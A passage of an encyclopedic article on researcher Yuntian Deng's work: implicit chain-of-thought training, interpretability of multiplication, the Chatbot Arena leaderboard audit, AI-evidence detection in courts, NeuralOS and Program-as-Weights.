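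The gains on GSM8K were smaller. Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored 51% without writing steps, compared with 38% when trained on answers alone and 68% with written steps. Microsoft's Phi-3 barely benefited, going from 28% to 31%, although it scored 74% with written steps. The researchers lacked the computing power to test more than multiplication and school maths, so the 2024 results don't show how well the method works on other kinds of reasoning.

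Deng and colleagues also pointed out that Mistral's 51% beat the 44% GPT-4 scored when asked to answer directly. That comparison favors Mistral, because the researchers had fine-tuned it on about 378,000 problems in the style of the test, most written by GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 got five examples in its prompt. Mistral's improvement from 38% to 51% is better evidence for the method.

### Costs, and the loss of readable steps

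Training takes longer as the written steps get longer, and for multiplication their length grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Removing tokens faster can make training fail, as it did on seven-digit numbers at 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8. In two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one model learned the task and the other never recovered from a drop in accuracy. The 99% in the table is therefore what a successful run can achieve.

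A more general objection is that hidden reasoning is harder to oversee, because readers can't look for a faulty step when they see only the answer. Deng and colleagues acknowledged this loss in both papers and suggested two remedies in the second. Researchers could train a simple separate model to recover intermediate results from the hidden states, a method called probing. Developers could also train one model to answer with or without written steps, so that users could choose between readable reasoning and speed.

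They had not tried either remedy, and a result in the first paper was discouraging. Before the final round of training, the researchers could translate some of the emulator's predictions back into words that resembled the teacher's steps, but afterwards the words no longer made sense. A model that works in both modes also has a weakness, because the steps it writes in one mode may not show how it reaches an answer in the other.

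### Inside a model that learned to multiply

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, tried probing. Deng and Shieber were among the co-authors. They trained a network with only two layers, from scratch, to multiply four-digit numbers. With Stepwise Internalization it got every test problem right. With answers alone it got under 1%, and a 12-layer network did no better. (GPT-2 Small's 29% on the same task came from a pretrained model with ten times as many examples.)

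The difficulty lies in the middle digits of the answer. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, and call those of the two factors $a_i$ and $b_j$. The running total for digit $k$ of the answer is

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the last term is the carry (zero for the first digit). The answer digit is the last digit of $\hat{c}_k$. For 12 × 34, the first total is 2 × 4 = 8. The next is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The last is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. With four-digit numbers, a middle digit can depend on four products and on everything carried from the digits before it.

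The researchers could recover these running totals much more accurately from the network that had learned with steps than from the other one. They also found that the network that had learned with steps used attention in its first layer to pick out pairs of digits and store information about their products at various positions in the text. When the network wrote an answer digit, the second layer retrieved the relevant product information from those positions.

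The network trained on answers alone quickly learned the first two digits and the last, then the third, but did not learn the remaining four. Bai and colleagues also trained it to predict the running total at each answer digit, and it then reached 99% accuracy without any written steps. This suggests that written steps help largely by directing a model towards the right intermediate quantities. But the fix works only if someone knows those quantities in advance, as they do for multiplication. The probing also relied on knowing which quantities to look for, so its success is weak evidence that probing could help oversee a model whose intermediate steps nobody can specify.

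*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the digits in a line. Each step of long multiplication needs only nearby information when the products are laid out on a grid, and a network with 321 parameters is then enough. This is a good argument about multiplication, but language models receive numbers as a line of text, so they still face this difficulty.

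### Later methods

Deng's biography at CIFAR credits this work with introducing implicit reasoning as a research direction. By September 2025 the field had grown enough for Li, Fu and colleagues to write a long survey of it, *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Many newer methods keep some intermediate steps but don't put them into words. Coconut, by Hao and colleagues, feeds the model's last hidden state back in place of the next token, which gives the model extra rounds of computation before it answers.

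In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Coconut's training could collapse when they increased the number of these hidden steps. With five steps, accuracy dropped to 12.5%. The hidden states had become nearly identical and had lost almost all information about operations such as addition, though they still carried information about numbers. During training, the researchers added a second network that had to reproduce each written step from the matching hidden one. They tested the methods with GPT-2 on GSM8K, training on the problems that Deng and colleagues had made for their 2023 paper.

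| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens, including hidden steps |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.1% | 2.2 |
| Stepwise Internalization | 30.1% | 2.2 |
| Coconut | 36.6% | 12.2 |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT | 44.8% | 12.2 |
| Written steps | 42.7% | 27.6 |

SIM-CoT slightly outperformed written steps here, but it used more than five times as many tokens as Deng's method, which goes straight to the answer. The second network isn't needed in normal use, but researchers can keep it to translate hidden steps into words, which partly answers the objection about oversight. In June 2026, Solgi, Tian and Zhang wrote in *LoRi* that implicit methods were still often less accurate than written steps, though their own method came close to matching written steps on maths tests.

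Deng was one of 12 organizers of a workshop on the subject in Rio de Janeiro on 27 April 2026, according to ICLR's *Latent & Implicit Thinking* (2026). The panel discussed the main obstacles to getting large language models to reason well in hidden states. The topics in the call for papers included limitations and safety.

### Deng on human and machine reasoning

The workshop's premise was that written steps suit people but may not be the best medium for a neural network. Deng had made the same argument in his October 2024 interview with the University of Waterloo, saying that the most effective way for models to reason is "very likely to be different from the way humans reason" because their architecture differs so much from the brain. He added that the challenge is to teach them a better way when nobody knows what it is. Yet he explained his own method by comparing it to how babies learn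 to walk. They attend to individual muscle movements, which later become unconscious and leave them free to learn to dance.

That month he also discussed ChatGPT's arithmetic in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024). He said OpenAI's o1 struggled to multiply numbers of more than nine digits, though it was much better than GPT-4o, which had trouble with four. He considered multiplication a useful test of reasoning because a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily multiply ten-digit ones, while a language model trained on up to nine digits typically cannot. He thought o1's failures showed that models still had difficulty applying what they had learned to new cases.

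Deng's own multiplication results do not meet that standard. In the 2024 paper, the researchers trained and tested GPT-2 on numbers of the same length, so its 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers is no evidence that it could multiply ten-digit ones.

His remarks about ChatGPT describe the models of late 2024. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal online test, gives models seven multiplications, five times each, with numbers of up to nine digits. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but the answer key for that problem contained a rounding error at the time, so some earlier models may have deserved higher scores.

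## Professor at Waterloo since 2024: leaderboards, court evidence and neural software

Deng joined the University of Waterloo's Cheriton School of Computer Science as an assistant professor in August 2024. According to his Waterloo profile, he is also a faculty affiliate of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, and an associate of Harvard's engineering school. His homepage listed the same posts at the end of 2025. His Vector Institute profile also lists a visiting professorship at NVIDIA under Yejin Choi, but his homepage does not, so it may have ended. In December 2025 he became co-chief technical officer of ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review system for conferences on language processing.

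Deng's PhD student Wentao Zhang has been first author on several of the Waterloo papers. Zhang, Yang Young Lu and Deng built Interactive Training, which lets a person or an AI agent change the settings and data while a model is still training. Deng's most frequent collaborator at Waterloo is Pengyu Nie, a professor who works on software engineering. Deng, Nie and Yinxi Li showed that trivial changes to the layout of code, such as extra spaces, alter how a language model splits it into tokens and can substantially change the model's behaviour.

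In his October 2024 interview with the University of Waterloo, Deng advised students to try research before committing to a PhD in language processing, by joining a lab or reproducing papers to find out what the work feels like today. He said simple methods that scale up often have more impact than intricate hand-designed ones, and that much of the progress comes from engineering by large teams. He advised students to commit only if the work deeply excites them and they are willing to spend "their most productive years" on it.

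### The Leaderboard Illusion

In April 2025 Deng and 12 co-authors released an audit of Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard his group had checked WildBench against. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, the Canadian language-model company that led the project. Deng was one of the five outside researchers.

Cohere had an interest in the result because several of its models were on the leaderboard. The study began after Cohere staff noticed that voters were seeing one of these models, Aya Expanse, less often than commercial rivals. They disclosed this in the paper.

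Chatbot Arena's organisers turn users' votes in contests between two unnamed models into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find models that companies were testing privately, they collected 5,800 contests in early 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it launched Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. The models' answers can be wrong, so the counts are approximate.

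They also estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. The organisers had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters but listed only 47 as retired. The removals affected about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Retiring models matters because the mix of prompts changes. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model keeps a score based on the old mix, even if it would have done better or worse on the new one.

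### Why the best score misleads

The most serious charge was that a company could test many variants privately and publish only the one that scored best. Suppose ten models are equally good, with a true score of 1,200, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The ten scores will average about 1,200, but the highest will on average be about 1,215. For $N$ equally good models with error $\sigma$, the expected excess is

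$$\sigma \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_N)\right]$$

where each $Z$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. It comes to 0.56$\sigma$ for two models, 1.54$\sigma$ for ten and about 2$\sigma$ for 27. If the variants really differ in quality, the company also finds a better model, and that part of the gain is genuine.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

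The organisers first responded on social media that they published only the score of the model a company released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by this response because it did not address the problem of companies picking their best variant after seeing the scores. He wanted the leaderboard to show how many variants each company had tested and how the unreleased ones had scored.

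LMArena replied more fully in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many models as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Some of Cohere's models were part of the study. LMArena also objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the contests, not the 8.9% given in the paper. The difference was mostly one of definition, because the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models and adding open-weight ones brings it to 38.6%.

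LMArena had a stronger case on the size of the bias. In one place the paper reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assume. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an error of about 5 points per model. It also said that the scores of the two identical copies differed by no more than chance would predict. That is correct, but a company that publishes the best of several scores exploits chance differences. Four models fitted into a 17-point gap, so even 11 points could move a model up a few places.

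LMArena added that fresh votes soon remove the bias. If a model gains 15 points by luck from 2,000 test votes, and those votes still count, 2,000 new votes cut the excess to about 7.5 points, and 18,000 new votes cut it to 1.5. But a high score attracts the most attention at launch, before the new votes have corrected the ranking.

Another dispute concerned training on the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. When that share increased from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena questions, while its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test graded by a language model, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with real voters. The experiment is still good evidence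 that companies with more of this data can tune their models to the kind of question Arena users ask.

LMArena planned to state explicitly that all providers may test several variants, and to mark retired models. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a strict limit on private variants and permanent publication of every score.

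*The Leaderboard Illusion* kept its main claims when it appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025. Its abstract no longer names Meta, and describes one provider that tested 27 private variants before publishing a model that ranked second.

### AI-generated evidence in court

Deng also works on the technical side of a two-year, $700,000 Canadian project to build a tool that helps courts spot AI-generated evidence. He has compared detection to "hitting a moving target". In his 2020 work at Facebook, for example, the network that distinguished human text from machine text was trained on the output of particular language models, and a detector trained that way may miss text from a newer model.

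Courts also need a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 exhibits are fake, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag about 50 genuine exhibits along with the nine fakes, so a flagged exhibit has only about a 15% chance of being fake. A judge could use such a tool to decide which exhibits to examine more closely, but not as proof that one is fake.

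### NeuralOS, a computer screen drawn by a network

In July 2025 Deng's group released NeuralOS, a neural network that imitates a computer desktop. A user moves the mouse and clicks as usual, but the network draws every image on the screen, with no operating system behind it. In *NeuralOS*, Rivard, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggested that such a system could eventually adapt its interface to each user. They also saw it as a safe place to train AI agents that operate computers.

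The network predicts each screen image $x_t$ from the earlier images and the user's actions $a$ so far, much as a language model predicts the next token:

$$P(x_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a_{\le t})$$

It has two main parts. A recurrent network with 2.2 billion parameters tracks the computer's state, such as which windows are open behind others. The computation it needs per image stays the same however long the session lasts, whereas a transformer must process a growing history. A smaller diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise, then draws the screen. Both work on a compressed version of the image to save computation.

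To help the image model place the cursor accurately, Rivard and colleagues gave it a map with a bright spot at the mouse's position. This reduced the average error to about 1.5 pixels in each direction. An earlier version without the map was off by around 100 pixels.

The training data came from a simplified Ubuntu Linux desktop with four applications and a resolution of 512 by 384 pixels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 2,000 recordings by controlling the mouse, and a program that moved and clicked at random produced another 120,000. Each recording lasted 30 seconds, for a total of about 1,000 hours. Claude usually moved to a window's close button to click it, so the network learned to close windows when the cursor merely reached the button. The random recordings corrected this mistake.

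When the researchers trained both parts together from the start, the image model did not use the recurrent network's output, so they first trained the recurrent network alone to predict a blurry version of the next screen. Later they sometimes replaced the previous real image with one the model had generated, to train it to handle its own mistakes. This step addressed exposure bias, a problem Deng had worked on in text. Data processing and training took about four months and 23,000 hours of GPU time.

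NeuralOS ran at 18 images a second on one NVIDIA H100. People shown side-by-side clips of up to 20 seconds did only slightly better than chance at picking out the real desktop, but they watched recordings and could not try their own actions. At moments when the screen changed substantially, such as when an application opened, the network produced the right kind of change 37.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common of the 73 kinds would have scored 1.4%. Some of the errors may be in timing, since real applications vary in how long they take to open. The score is still too low for training agents reliably, because an agent would often see the wrong result of its click.

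The researchers also tested memory by creating a folder, closing the window and reopening it later. After a gap of 256 images, or about 17 seconds, the folder was still there in 62% of trials, even though the network had trained on gaps of only eight images. When nobody had created a folder, the network correctly showed none 98% of the time.

Rivard and colleagues also added the game Doom to NeuralOS without installing it. They pasted an icon onto recordings of the desktop, inserted fake double-clicks and spliced in footage of the game with the player's key presses. After training on these recordings, NeuralOS could open the game, respond to the controls and close it. It still handled detailed keyboard input poorly, which the researchers attributed to limited computing power. This weakness rules out most ordinary uses of a computer, such as writing a document.

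### Program-as-Weights

Deng's next project also replaces hand-written software with a network, but for much smaller jobs. Some tasks are easy to describe but hard to program with rules, such as deciding whether an email is urgent or repairing badly formatted data. Developers often send each case to a large language model over the internet, which costs money every time and stops working as intended if the provider changes the model. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) proposed using larger models once to produce a small file that does the job on the user's own computer. Deng was the last of six authors, who also included Nie and Deng's doctoral adviser Stuart Shieber.

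The system has a compiler and an interpreter, named after the programs that translate and run code. The interpreter is Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which stays the same for every task. To compile a task, an ordinary four-billion-parameter model first rewrites the user's description clearly and adds a few examples. A second model of the same size, which the researchers trained for this purpose, reads both versions and produces an adapter, a set of corrections to the interpreter's parameters.

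A full set of corrections would be as large as the interpreter itself. The compiler instead uses LoRA, a standard method that writes the correction to each grid of parameters $W$ as the product of two thin grids:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, the two thin grids at the size used here contain 128,000 numbers instead of a million. The compiler doesn't produce even those directly. It chooses how to mix 64 ready-made versions of each, which are shared by all tasks:

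$$A = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \alpha_n A_n, \qquad B = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \beta_n B_n$$

The finished adapter is 23 megabytes. The interpreter loads it, reads the rewritten description and the user's input, and generates the answer. On a MacBook with an M3 chip, it produces about 30 tokens a second.

Zhang and colleagues trained the compiler on FuzzyBench, ten million examples that they generated with GPT-5.2. They tested it on descriptions that were not in the training data, four existing datasets and 1,618 descriptions submitted by users. They compared it with giving the description directly to a language model. The results are accuracy scores, except for text messages, where the score is F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms.

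| Test | Qwen3-0.6B, prompted | Program-as-Weights | Qwen3-32B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzyBench | 9.8% | 73.8% | 68.7% |
| Users' descriptions | – | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| YouTube comments | 52.8% | 90.4% | 93.6% |
| Text messages (F1) | 0.0% | 80.8% | 89.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 89.6% | 95.8% | 98.1% |
| IMDB film reviews | 66.9% | 90.6% | 94.6% |

Program-as-Weights performs far better than the same small model without an adapter. The comparison with the 32-billion-parameter model is closer than the first row suggests, because the compiler had trained on millions of examples in FuzzyBench's style and Qwen3-32B had not. The two nearly tied on users' own descriptions, and the larger model did better on all four outside datasets. A near tie is still a good result for Program-as-Weights, since it needs about a fiftieth of the memory. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, which has fewer parameters than Qwen3-32B,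 scored 85% on FuzzyBench, so a stronger model of moderate size would still beat Program-as-Weights.

Fine-tuning the whole 0.6-billion-parameter model on the same data, without a compiler, reached 58.4%. Making a separate adapter for each task therefore accounts for a good part of the gain. Rewriting the description helped most when it had heavy typos, raising accuracy from 56.6% to 61.1%.

Replacing the compiler with one that can read images let the interpreter answer questions about pictures it never saw. It beat vision models of up to four billion parameters on circuit diagrams, molecule diagrams and sheet music. On IM2LATEX-100K, the collection of formulas Deng built at Harvard, it scored 18%, compared with about 40% for those models. The long examples in the rewritten description used up too much of the text length the small interpreter could handle.

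### Training each function separately

The first compiler predicts an adapter in one pass, without testing or correcting it. *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) uses that prediction as a starting point. Two larger models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, write 2,400 examples of the task, and the system fine-tunes the adapter on them for 100 steps. The interpreter is unchanged and runs without the larger models once training ends. Compiling takes about 51 seconds on an NVIDIA B300 instead of a few seconds, a short wait for a function that someone will use thousands of times.

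In the version presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026, the new method scored 83.6% on a test called FuzzyBench-Focus, compared with 22.4% for the first compiler. An earlier version of the paper called the test FuzzyBench-Hard and described it as the part of FuzzyBench on which the first compiler had produced no exact matches. The first compiler could still score 22.4% because GPT-5.5 judged whether each answer was right and accepted differences in formatting. Because the test was selected this way, the gap greatly overstates the first compiler's weakness on ordinary tasks, where its paper reports 73.8%.

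The result helps explain those failures. The interpreter was the same in both cases, so most of the tasks must have been within the small model's abilities, and the first compiler had failed to find the right adapter. However, GPT-5.5 both wrote some of the training examples and graded the answers, so it may have favoured a model trained to answer as it does. Deng, Nie and Shieber have put the compiler online for the public and used it to build a website helper and a 3D avatar that follows spoken-style commands. They have left systematic user studies for later.
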